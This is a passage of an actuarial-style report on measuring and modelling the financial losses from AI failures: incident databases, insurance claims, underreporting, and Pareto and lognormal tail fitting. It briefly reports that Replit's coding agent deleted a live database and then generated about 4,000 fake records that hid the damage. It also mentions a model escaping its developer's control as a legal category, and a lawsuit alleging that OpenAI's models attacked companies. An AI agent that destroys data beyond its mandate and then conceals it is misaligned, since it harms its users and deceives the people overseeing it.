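The Preparedness Framework's definition may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate the cybersecurity risk of the company's new model.

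The thresholds for people and for money don't match. At $13.7 million each, 51 deaths come to about $700 million, fairly close to California's $1 billion threshold. But 51 serious injuries come to only about $73 million. For the Preparedness Framework, 2,000 deaths come to about $27 billion, while $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, corresponds to about 14,600 deaths.

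The dollar thresholds in OpenAI's two documents differ by a factor of at least 200. If losses follow a Pareto tail throughout this range, a loss above $200 billion is about 580 times less likely than one above $1 billion when α is 1.2, and about 40 times less likely when α is 0.7. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI could therefore give very different probabilities of a "catastrophe" if each had a different document in mind. Each document sets a size of loss, on the horizontal axis of the exceedance curve, but neither gives a probability, on the vertical axis, above which the risk is unacceptable.

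Under SB 53, an event is catastrophic only if it is large enough and the model did one of the following: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a coding agent accidentally destroyed records worth $2 billion while using permissions its owner had given it, the law's definition probably wouldn't cover the loss. A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the damage and the conduct as alternatives. On that reading, the accidental deletion would count, and so would a model escaping control without harming anyone.

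The definition also changed as the bill moved through the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and counted damage to "rights in money or property". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* summarizes an early version as covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, an AI system that stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies could have passed the $1 billion threshold, but under the final wording it would pass only if a court treated the thefts as one incident.

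## Collecting the AI losses on record and correcting for those missing

After deciding what counts as a failure and whose loss to measure, an analyst looks for past examples. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents but rarely give their cost. Courts and insurers put amounts on far fewer losses, and those losses aren't typical.

### What the incident databases contain

Editors choose the entries in two of the public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. AIAAIC also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third database, which groups news reports about the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three and removed OECD records that described no actual harm or no contribution from AI. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of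 which 6,129 came only from the OECD's database.

The companies that built or used the AI reported fewer than 2% of these incidents themselves. Their financial filings don't make up for this. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies told US investors before and afterwards. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its list of risks to refer to what had happened.

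The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to entries from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567, while the category for AI safety problems, failures and limitations has 314, so only about a fifth of the records resemble what a coding agent might do by mistake.

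Even the number of incidents in a given year is uncertain. TechRound reported that the AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, but *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives MIT's count for that year as 453. Part of the gap probably comes from cases that editors added later. If so, a database's count for the latest year will usually be too low.

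Many entries in the AI Incident Database have no obvious financial loss. One on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. Deepfakes dominated the 2025 entries. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), written for insurance brokers, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deepfakes stand out again, along with copyright suits. Companies that deploy AI, as our software company does with its coding agent, rarely appear in that study. They may have had few losses so far, or they may have kept them private, and we can't tell which from a count of public incidents.

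An AI incident with no recorded cost may still have caused losses. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traces five kinds of high-impact incident to their legal and financial consequences, using only database records and the articles they cite. It marks a step "not reported" when the records contain no mention of any action. Counting those gaps as zero would make the average loss too low, while dropping the incidents would probably make it too high, since expensive outcomes are more likely to be reported.

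### Why severity ratings can't be averaged into money

The MIT tracker rates the severity of each incident on ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind has three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm the raters inferred from the description. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in total, none of them in dollars.

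The ratings are ordinal, so they put harms in order without measuring the distance between them. A severe harm is worse than a moderate one, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Giudici and colleagues point out that such ratings support a ranking without assuming distances that nobody has measured.

Suppose minor is 1, moderate is 2 and severe is 3. Agent A has had two moderate failures, and agent B has had one minor and one severe failure. Both have an average rating of 2. Their average cost depends on what each rating is worth:

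| Cost of a minor, moderate and severe failure | Agent A's average | Agent B's average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, $100,000 and $150,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| $10,000, $100,000 and $10 million | $100,000 | $5 million |

Both rows are consistent with the ratings, but agent A is more expensive in one and agent B in the other. Combining the ten kinds of harm adds another problem, because a severe loss of privacy and a severe physical injury have the same rating but may not cost the same.

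The top severity category is the most problematic because it has no upper limit, so a $10 million loss and a $1 billion loss can both be "severe". With a heavy tail, the sizes of the losses in that category determine most of the average.

An analyst can still use the ratings to decide which incidents to investigate. Suppose a database has 1,200 minor incidents, 270 moderate ones and 30 severe ones. Researchers work out the cost of all 30 severe incidents and of a random 30 from each of the other groups, and find averages of $8,000, $90,000 and $6 million. Weighting each average by its group's share of the database gives

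0.80 × $8,000 + 0.18 × $90,000 + 0.02 × $6,000,000 = $142,600

The unweighted average loss across the 90 investigated incidents would have been about $2 million. The weights correct for how the researchers chose those incidents, but not for incidents that never reached the database.

Giudici and colleagues use severity ratings instead of money. They apply versions of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to calculate how concentrated the ratings are for each kind of harm. The ratings are most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. This may help a regulator decide where to look first, but an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium.

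### What courts and insurers add

Lawsuits sometimes end with an exact amount, but counting them requires a definition of an AI lawsuit. Trout and colleagues started with 411 distinct cases from a George Washington University database and kept the 217 that involved generative or frontier AI, of which 173 were filed between 2023 and 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports more than 700 US suits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. One estimate puts consumer suits at about 800 in 2025 alone. The average payment per lawsuit therefore depends heavily on which count is used.

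Most of these suits will never produce a public loss figure. A filing is an allegation, and many cases settle before a judge decides anything. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examines the opinions US federal judges have written about AI. The number of these opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but only about 13% concern generative AI. The harms in them match poorly with those in the incident databases, so an analyst can't use one source to fill in the costs missing from the other.

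Insurers know what they paid on a claim, but often don't know whether AI was involved. In November 2026, Allianz Commercial, which insures businesses, published a report on AI claims. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it wouldn't make the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. According to Hinton, Allianz explains that most AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers lawsuits against a company's executives. Employees often use AI tools without approval or documentation, so the person handling the claim may never learn that AI was involved.

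Allianz divides AI losses into four groups:

- direct losses, where an AI system's own mistake or decision causes the harm
- related losses, where the dispute is about AI, as when shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about a company's technology ("AI washing")
- accelerated losses, where AI makes fraud or cyberattacks larger or more convincing
- dependency losses, where something else fails and the victim's reliance on AI makes the damage worse

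A large retailer had a loss of the last kind when an outage hit the platform that ran its AI tools for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. AI didn't cause the outage, but distribution centers had to switch to paper, which led to wrong items, inventory problems and delays. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

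Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is an informed opinion from a company that sells insurance, and it includes no estimate of the size of the hidden losses. The low count could also mean that most losses haven't happened yet. Allianz's *AI Risk* itself notes that losses tend to lag behind the adoption of a technology.

If claims handlers have mislabeled AI losses, an insurer can take a random sample of closed cyber and liability claims, check each for AI involvement and scale up the result. This won't help if the losses haven't happened yet. There is some evidence of mislabeling. Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that underwriters surveyed said AI claims are emerging in lawyers' professional liability insurance. Such a claim would normally be recorded as an ordinary professional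 mistake.

### Ten losses on record

The table below lists ten AI-related losses by size, with unknown amounts last. The figures for Air Canada, Arup and Google come from the CSIS report mentioned earlier, and the range for the wrongful death suits comes from Trout and colleagues. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes Anthropic's settlement as the largest copyright settlement in history. The newest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Novak Jones reported in November in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (2026).

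| Loss | Amount | Date | Who pays | How firm the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund policy | C$812 | 2022, award in 2024 | Air Canada | Legal award |
| Criminals defraud Arup with a deepfake of its executives | $25 million | 2024 | Arup | Money already lost |
| Chatbots allegedly contribute to users' deaths | Millions or tens of millions per case | Suits in 2025 and 2026 | AI companies, if they settle or lose | Forecast |
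| Driver-assist system allegedly misses a vehicle in a truck's blind spot | About $100 million | Open in 2026 | Insurers | Insurer's estimate |
| Shareholders sue over AI washing | About $100 million | Open in 2026 | Insurers | Insurer's estimate |
| Google's AI search summaries allegedly defame a solar company | $110 million | 2025 | Google, if it loses | Plaintiff's demand |
| Anthropic settles a copyright suit over training data | $1.5 billion | 2025 | Anthropic | Agreed settlement |
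| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown | No figure |
| Outage disables a retailer's AI tools | Unknown | By 2026 | Retailer and insurer | No public figure |
| OpenAI's models allegedly attack Hugging Face and other companies | Undecided | Suit in November 2026 | OpenAI, if it loses | Open lawsuit |

Only Air Canada, Arup and Anthropic have lost or agreed to pay a known amount. These amounts average about $508 million, and Anthropic's makes up almost all of the total.

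Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, so it arguably wasn't a failure. Leaving it out reduces the average loss to about $12.5 million. Arup's loss counts only if the definition of a failure includes misuse. If only accidents count, the only remaining loss is Air Canada's, which was 812 Canadian dollars.

AI washing is also a doubtful case, since an executive can exaggerate what a system does even if it works perfectly. For the retailer, the answer depends on whether an outage that AI made worse counts as an AI failure.

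The two $100 million estimates are less precise than they look. Allianz's press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), gives shareholder suits and accidents involving vehicle safety systems as examples, and says "these cases" could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total. Hinton takes this to mean $100 million each, but it could also mean $100 million for all of them together.

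The table leaves out losses reported only as a total. For example, the FBI put the cost of AI-related cybercrime to Americans at $893 million in 2025. That total could come from about 36 frauds as large as Arup's or from 100,000 frauds of about $9,000 each, and the two cost distributions would be very different.

### Losses that never reach the record

The deletion that cost our software company $1 million would probably not appear in any of these sources. The engineers restored a backup, the customers who sued would most likely sign confidential settlements, and the insurer could file its $216,000 payment under cyber or technology errors. If the agent had corrupted the data instead of deleting it, the company might not have noticed. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail silently, appearing healthy while producing plausible but wrong results.

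Small losses are especially likely to go unrecorded, which makes the average recorded loss too high. In the earlier example, the agent caused 19 repairs of $5,000 and one outage of $1 million in a year, for an average of $54,750. If only the outage is recorded, the average becomes $1 million, about 18 times the true figure, and the frequency is one-twentieth of the true figure. The total is only 9% too low. Fitting a distribution only to losses above a reporting threshold can correct for part of this.

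Secret settlements remove larger losses from the record, so the recorded total is too low. Their effect on the shape of the distribution is harder to predict. In the United States, a judge has to approve a class-action settlement, so the amount of a settlement like Anthropic's becomes public, while individual settlements can stay private. If the missing losses are mostly medium-sized, the tail will look heavier than it is. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

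Slow claims make recent losses look too small. Two years after the deletion, the software company has paid only $650,000 of its eventual $1 million, because the lawsuits and the fine come in the third year. Rapid growth makes this worse. If the number of failures doubles every year, three-quarters of all failures so far are less than two years old. Even if every one of them eventually costs $1 million, the average on record will be at most

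0.75 × $650,000 + 0.25 × $1,000,000 ≈ $740,000

Actuaries correct for this by measuring how much older claims grew between their second year and their last. Here they grew by a factor of about 1.54, so an actuary would multiply two-year-old claims by 1.54. The correction assumes that new claims will grow like the old ones, which is doubtful for AI because there are few old claims and the first wrongful death suits have little in common with a refund dispute.

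Journalists tend to choose AI failures that are striking, whether or not they are expensive. A chatbot that tells a student to die will make the news even if nobody loses any money, whereas an agent that quietly overpays suppliers by $3 million probably won't. An estimate based on news reports will therefore give too much weight to deaths, scandals and famous companies, and too little to ordinary business losses. This can make the estimated average cost too high or too low. Press coverage also affects apparent trends, because journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it and may stop covering a kind of mistake once it becomes familiar.

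AI's part in a loss is often hard to prove, which mostly makes the count too low. A victim of fraud can't always tell whether a message came from a person or a language model. When a company does suspect AI, the model's developer, the data provider, the firm that installed the system and the company's own staff may dispute who was responsible, as Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes. An analyst can also overstate AI's share by attributing the whole cost of the retailer's outage to it when the retailer would have lost some of that money anyway.

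If two databases collect incidents independently, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose one has 300 incidents, the other has 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there must be 1,000 in total:

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

The two databases contain 440 different incidents between them, so both have missed 560 of the estimated 1,000. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. For AI incidents, it will usually underestimate the total, because the databases rely on much of the same news coverage and therefore overlap more than independent ones would. Neither database has much chance of including a confidential settlement, so the method can't count those.

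### Whether failures are becoming rarer and more expensive

Past losses are a better guide to future ones if the underlying pattern is stable. Trout and colleagues report that incidents per unit of use have fallen and that the worst losses have grown. The evidence for the fall in incident rate is much better.

The first trend is based on an index of incidents and an index of usage, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index is the average of four series: generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on such things as removed content and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double.

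By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77, growing roughly 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.26, growing roughly 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 0.196, the 80% drop mentioned earlier.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, and then each pair. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out news reports and lawsuits, so it relied only on the companies' figures, which hardly cover 2023. Other counts of incidents also grew much more slowly than usage. The MIT tracker's count rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025, or about 59% a year, and *Visible to the Court* cites growth of 20% to 30% a year in reported incidents.

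However, all of these counts include only reported incidents. If the share of incidents that were reported fell from 10% in 2023 to 2% in 2025, the ratio would fall by 80% even if the technology had not improved. Such a drop is conceivable, because newsrooms and courts can't expand 19-fold in two years. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database far outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

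Only one comparison could be made within a single company. OpenAI's count of moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This figure is imperfect because the count rises when OpenAI looks harder for violations, and it includes harms that OpenAI prevented.

Trout and colleagues list other weaknesses. The indices cover only three years, mix actual harms with near misses and allegations, and mostly measure consumer use, although the researchers are mainly concerned with businesses and agents. Growth in the amount of data processed also overstates growth in use, partly because newer models take many more steps to answer a question. Some decline in incidents per unit of use is plausible for consumer chatbots, but I think that reading is probably too strong for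 agents in companies, where failures are easiest to hide.

The evidence that the largest losses are growing consists mainly of examples, such as the award against Air Canada, the suit against Google and the wrongful death suits. The Air Canada award became famous because it was odd, and it was almost certainly not the largest AI loss of its year. It is also final, while the $110 million in the Google case is the amount demanded by the plaintiff, a solar company called Wolf River Electric. Trout and colleagues report that the company lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Comparing old awards with new demands exaggerates any increase, because plaintiffs usually receive less than they ask for.

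The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of losses, even if the cost distribution stays the same. In a Pareto tail, the typical largest of n losses is proportional to n^(1/α). If the number of incidents rises 3.77-fold, the typical largest loss roughly triples when α is 1.2 and grows almost sevenfold when α is 0.7. A series of record losses is therefore weak evidence that individual failures have become more dangerous.

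A better argument rests on what the systems can do. Companies are giving AI agents more consequential work, and Trout and colleagues cite research in which capabilities improved faster than reliability. A coding agent that can change live systems can do more damage than one that only suggests code, even if no one has recorded such damage yet.

If the ratio of 0.196 is right, the average cost of an incident would have to rise about fivefold for losses per unit of use to stay the same. But with 3.77 times as many incidents, total losses would grow unless the average cost fell by almost three-quarters.

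## Fitting a distribution to recorded losses

To estimate the chance of a loss of a size that hasn't been recorded, an analyst fits a probability distribution to past losses. The distribution is fairly safe to use between the recorded amounts but risky to use beyond the largest one. Actuaries have a standard procedure for fitting it, and most of it also works for AI losses if enough have been recorded.

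### Bringing old losses up to date

Suppose a group of software companies has recorded every coding-agent failure since 2023 that cost more than $100,000. Prices have risen by 9% since then, and a typical outage now affects twice as many customers. A failure that cost $400,000 in 2023 would cost about $872,000 today.

Growth in use can raise the number of failures, the cost of each one, or both. If the companies give their agents twice as many tasks, they will have more failures, but each will cost about the same. If each database serves twice as many customers, each deletion will cost about twice as much. This adjustment should include only growth that raises the cost of each failure.

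The adjustment also changes the reporting threshold. Shevchenko and Temnov (2009) point this out for bank losses in *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold*. The 2023 threshold of $100,000 becomes $218,000 in today's terms, so a failure that would cost $150,000 today is recorded if it happened in 2026 but not if it happened in 2023. An analyst who assumed a threshold of $100,000 throughout would conclude that small losses used to be rarer than they were. Giving each year its own threshold in the fit corrects this.

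This assumes that the analyst knows the trend. A price index corrects for inflation, but no index measures how much more damage an agent can do than three years ago. An analyst can estimate an unknown trend from the losses themselves, but Shevchenko and Temnov consider that a complex problem and don't attempt it.

### Separating ordinary losses from extreme ones

If an analyst fits one curve to all the losses, the small ones largely determine its shape because there are so many of them. A thousand $5,000 repairs are little help in estimating the chance of a $30 million deletion. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, describe how insurers often model ordinary and large claims separately and then join the two curves at a threshold u. Above u, the joined curve is

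P(X > x) = P(X > u) × P(X > x, given X > u)

If 20 of 200 recorded losses exceed $1 million, the chance that a failure costs more than $1 million is 10%. If the tail curve gives a 5% chance that one of these large losses exceeds $10 million, the chance that any one failure costs more than $10 million is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a similar model for AI systems that have no loss records yet. The model usually draws from the distribution for a comparable non-AI process but, with a small probability ε, draws from a heavy tail instead. An expert can choose ε and the heaviness of the tail. These choices rest only on the expert's opinion until data arrive and the analyst revises them.

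For the tail, the usual choice is the generalized Pareto distribution. If y is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, then

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, it equals 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. When ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and when ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If β = ξu, the formula reduces to the ordinary Pareto used in earlier sections.

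Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, gives a reason to use this formula. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved that for a very wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution more closely as the threshold rises. The result resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities approach a bell curve even if the quantities don't follow one. An analyst can therefore model the tail without knowing the distribution it came from.

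The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. A lognormal's ξ falls toward zero as the threshold rises, but if σ is large, its tail can look like a Pareto at any threshold an analyst is likely to use.

### Choosing the threshold

Ordinary losses distort the tail if the threshold is too low, and too few losses remain to fit if it is too high. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They write that in most cases the change from ordinary to extreme is gradual, so no correct threshold exists. They suggest keeping at least about 20 losses above the threshold.

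A common method is to fit the tail at a series of rising thresholds and pick the one beyond which ξ stops changing much. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) recommends a more automatic method, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data at each threshold and picks the threshold where that gap is smallest. In a deliberately difficult test, this method needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to work well.

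The choice can matter a great deal. Belzile and Davison applied most of the methods to rainfall data from 139 summers in Padua, which included 3,311 rainy days. The 14 methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution gave estimates of 108 to 125 millimeters for the once-in-a-century daily rainfall, although their thresholds differed widely. The other methods, mostly based on the Hill estimator, gave estimates of 48 to 348 millimeters.

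The close agreement among the first 14 may not carry over to AI losses. Rainfall has a fairly light tail, and in Belzile and Davison's simulations the standard way of fitting a generalized Pareto got worse once ξ reached 0.5 (an α of 2). The published estimates for cyber and bank losses are all in that range, although Belzile and Davison say such heavy tails are rare in practice. For one set of marine liability claims that Albrecher and Beirlant discuss, α varies between about 0.9 and 1.25 depending on the threshold, so the choice of threshold determines whether the estimated average loss is finite.

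An error range based on a single threshold is usually too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) includes this uncertainty by resampling the data many times, so the final range reflects the different thresholds the data could support.

### Losses with missing or incomplete amounts

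Analysts usually fit a curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded losses most probable. If companies report only losses above an amount L, the probability density of a recorded loss x is

f(x) / (1 − F(L))

where f is the density for all losses and F(L) is the chance that a loss is too small to report. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) uses this correction for banks, which have to record only losses above a minimum. The analyst also has to correct the frequency. If companies report 30 losses a year and the fitted curve puts 40% of losses below L, the true number is about 50.

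Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, calculated the error a bank with lognormal losses can make if it skips both corrections. Its estimate of the annual total exceeded in only one year in a thousand can be about 35% too low when σ is 1 and more than 50% too low when σ is 2. Luo and colleagues consider even a corrected fit impractical if more than 60% of the losses are missing. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted entirely above L avoids the problem but doesn't describe smaller losses.

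Records of large losses can also be incomplete. If an insurer has paid up to its policy limit, or a lawsuit is still open, the analyst knows only that the loss is at least some amount c. The likelihood should then use the probability of a loss above c instead of the density at c.

### Ten losses above $1 million

Suppose the companies have found ten losses above $1 million. In millions of dollars, they are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1, 4.5 and 20. These figures are invented, but a sample of this size and shape would be typical for a new kind of loss.

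The Hill estimator gives an α of about 1.15 and an average loss of about $7.5 million. The ten losses themselves average only $3.9 million. The fitted average is higher because 63% of it comes from losses above $20 million, which is more than any loss in the sample. It also changes a lot if the analyst treats the data differently:

| Change to the analysis | α | Average loss above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
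| None | 1.15 | $7.5 million |
| Leave out the $20 million loss | 1.58 | $2.7 million |
| Replace it with a $90 million loss | 0.98 | infinite |
| Treat $20 million as a policy limit that the true loss may exceed | 1.04 | $28 million |
| Raise the threshold to $2 million | 1.07 | $13 million |
| Raise the threshold to $3 million | 1.28 | $5.2 million |
| Fit a generalized Pareto, with β free | 1.27 | $5.4 million |

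For the two higher thresholds, the average combines the recorded losses below the threshold with the fitted tail above it.

All the rows except the second and third use the same ten payments, yet their averages differ by a factor of more than five. Other loss data can also produce an infinite average. Chen and Wang cite a study of operational losses in eight lines of bank business that estimated α below 1 in six of them, although only two were significantly below 1.

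An analyst could also fit a lognormal to the ten losses. The average and standard deviation of their logarithms give a median of $2.4 million and a σ of 0.82. Under this curve, one loss in a thousand is larger than about $30 million, compared with about $400 million under the Pareto.

Ten losses are too few to choose between the Pareto and the lognormal. The two differ mainly in how likely they make very large losses, and a sample this small probably won't include one. The Pareto gives a 2% chance that a loss exceeds $30 million, and the lognormal gives 0.1%. The chance that none of the ten exceeds $30 million is therefore 82% under the Pareto and 99% under the lognormal. The companies would need about 150 losses before having none above $30 million was good evidence against the Pareto.

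The $30 million figure also contains a mistake. This lognormal puts 15% of losses below $1 million, but the companies collected only losses above that amount. With the correction for unreported losses, the best-fitting lognormal has a σ of about 3.5 and a one-in-a-thousand loss of about $200 million. Other lognormals fit almost as well:

| Curve | One-in-a-thousand loss | Average loss above $1 million | Likelihood of the ten losses, compared with the Pareto |
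|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.15 | $400 million | $7.5 million | 100% |
| Corrected lognormal, σ = 3.5 | $200 million | $4.5 million | 101% |
| Corrected lognormal, σ = 2 | $100 million | $3.7 million | 97% |
| Corrected lognormal, σ = 1.5 | $62 million | $3.4 million | 86% |
| Uncorrected lognormal, σ = 0.82 | $30 million | $3.3 million | 3% |

The Pareto appears to fit much better than an ordinary lognormal, but the two fit equally well once the lognormal is corrected by cutting it off at a threshold. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) explains that the Pareto is a special case of this truncated lognormal, so the best truncated lognormal can never fit worse than the Pareto.

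The corrected curves give very different estimates of how many losses below $1 million went uncollected. With σ at 3.5, there would be about 5,000 smaller losses for every one above $1 million, and the median loss would be about $4. With σ at 2, there would be about 15 smaller losses for each large one, and with σ at 1.5, between three and four. In all three cases, the share of losses missing is well beyond the 60% limit. The companies could help narrow the range by counting their smaller failures, without working out what each one cost. A count of about 150 would favor a σ of 2, if a single lognormal describes losses of all sizes.

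A more direct test is to divide each loss by the threshold, take the logarithms of the results, and divide their standard deviation by their average. This ratio is 1 for a Pareto and lower for a lognormal. The ten losses give a ratio of almost exactly 1, but this is weak evidence for the Pareto, because the lognormal with σ at 2 has a true ratio of 0.88 and chance alone can easily move the ratio by 0.2 in a sample of ten. It would take several hundred losses to tell these two curves apart reliably.

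*Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) used this test to settle a dispute between two economists who had drawn opposite conclusions from the same US census. It found that the populations of roughly the 1,000 largest cities follow a Pareto with an α of about 1.4, while a lognormal describes the smaller ones better. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* applied a more general test to simulated data and found that with 100 observations or fewer, the test typically couldn't reject a Pareto even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) shows that the sample has to be larger still if the records give only ranges, such as "tens of millions".

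### When to fit and when to stop

Even ten losses can be enough for an insurer with a low policy limit. If the limit is $5 million, every curve in the last table gives an average payment between $2.4 million and $2.7 million, so the insurer could use any of them.

When losses are uncapped, 20 large ones are a reasonable minimum for attempting a fit, and *Power-law distributions in empirical data* suggests about 50 for reliable parameters. Both are rules of thumb, and estimating an average that depends on a heavy tail can require hundreds, given the error of α shown earlier. A better reason to stop fitting is that reasonable choices of curve and threshold lead to different decisions. If a company would survive a $62 million loss but not a $400 million one, it can't determine from the ten losses whether its one-in-a-thousand failure would be fatal.

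An analyst can sometimes enlarge the sample by including smaller events of the same kind. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, started with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, but considered the six from the last decade too few to fit. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 smaller events that each hit at least two organizations. They measured size by the number of victims, giving more weight to victims from years with fewer claims. A Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.7 to 0.85 was plausible for these events, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times rarer.

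This method assumes that small and large events follow the same curve and that the number of victims is a good guide to cost. The second held only roughly in the claims data, where one of the four catastrophes ranked seventh by number of victims. For the coding agent, the companies could count deletions that backups undid as smaller versions of a permanent deletion. But a permanent deletion also requires the backups to fail, so it may not follow the same curve.

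AI systems also change faster than large losses accumulate. Suppose the companies together have ten losses a year above $1 million, and records more than two years old no longer describe the agents they use. They will then never have more than about 20 relevant losses.

Some changes do little harm to a fit. If every failure becomes twice as expensive and the tail is Pareto from $500,000 upwards, α and the average of the losses above $1 million stay the same, but there are about 2.2 times as many of those losses. A new kind of failure is much harder to account for. If the companies' old agents could only suggest code and their new ones can delete backups, no adjustment to the old losses will produce the cost of a deleted backup. And if the largest losses are growing, as Trout and colleagues believe, a tail fitted to old losses will be too light.

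Analysts mostly can't yet fit a distribution to AI agents' own losses. Xu and colleagues write that systematic claim histories for agents don't exist, so they assume severities and check the scale against losses from outside AI. An analyst with a handful of AI losses can still list them, report how many exceeded each amount, and leave the tail unfitted. Insurers sometimes have to set a price with even less data. Albrecher and Beirlant note that some risks have no data points at all, and that when data are scarce, insurers combine what they have with losses from related risks and expert opinion.

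## Borrowing loss data from other fields

An analyst with little or no data on AI losses can start with loss data from another field, such as cyberattacks or human error. Borrowed data can give a reasonable estimate of the typical loss. It is much less reliable for the largest losses, because researchers disagree about how likely extreme losses are even in fields with far more data than AI.

### Choosing a stand-in

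The natural stand-in for a coding agent that deletes a customer database is an engineer who deletes one by mistake. A stand-in works best when it matches the AI failure in how the harm happens, who bears the loss, how far the loss can spread, and the legal setting.

What makes a loss large depends on how it happened. A deletion costs more when the outage is long and the backups are poor, while a data theft costs more when it exposes more people. A ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's data and demand payment, therefore resembles a deletion more closely than a data theft does. Even an engineer's accidental deletion isn't a perfect match for one by an AI. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, it also generated about 4,000 fake records that hid the damage, according to Trout and colleagues. Engineers rarely do that, and fake records slow the repair.

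Borrowed loss amounts can be wrong by a large factor if they cover a different party's losses than the estimate does. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that cyber insurance covers only 28% of the insured company's losses in the average breach. An insurer's payment of $280,000 could therefore correspond to a $1 million loss. Dividing every payment by 0.28 wouldn't fix the data, because policy limits cap the largest payments.

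Records of engineers' mistakes may suit a company that uses one AI agent, but not an insurer that covers thousands of agents. Engineers usually make mistakes one at a time, while an update to an AI model can change the behavior of agents at thousands of companies on the same day. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Home insurers can also face many losses at once, so they use hurricane and earthquake models as well as records of single fires.

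The same failure can cost more in one place than another because of the law. In Illinois, a company that carelessly mishandles fingerprints or face scans can owe each victim $1,000. A leak affecting 10,000 people could cost it $10 million there, but very little where victims have to prove a financial loss.

The table compares possible stand-ins for the coding agent.

| Stand-in | Mechanism | Who bears the loss | How far it spreads | Legal setting |
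|---|---|---|---|---|
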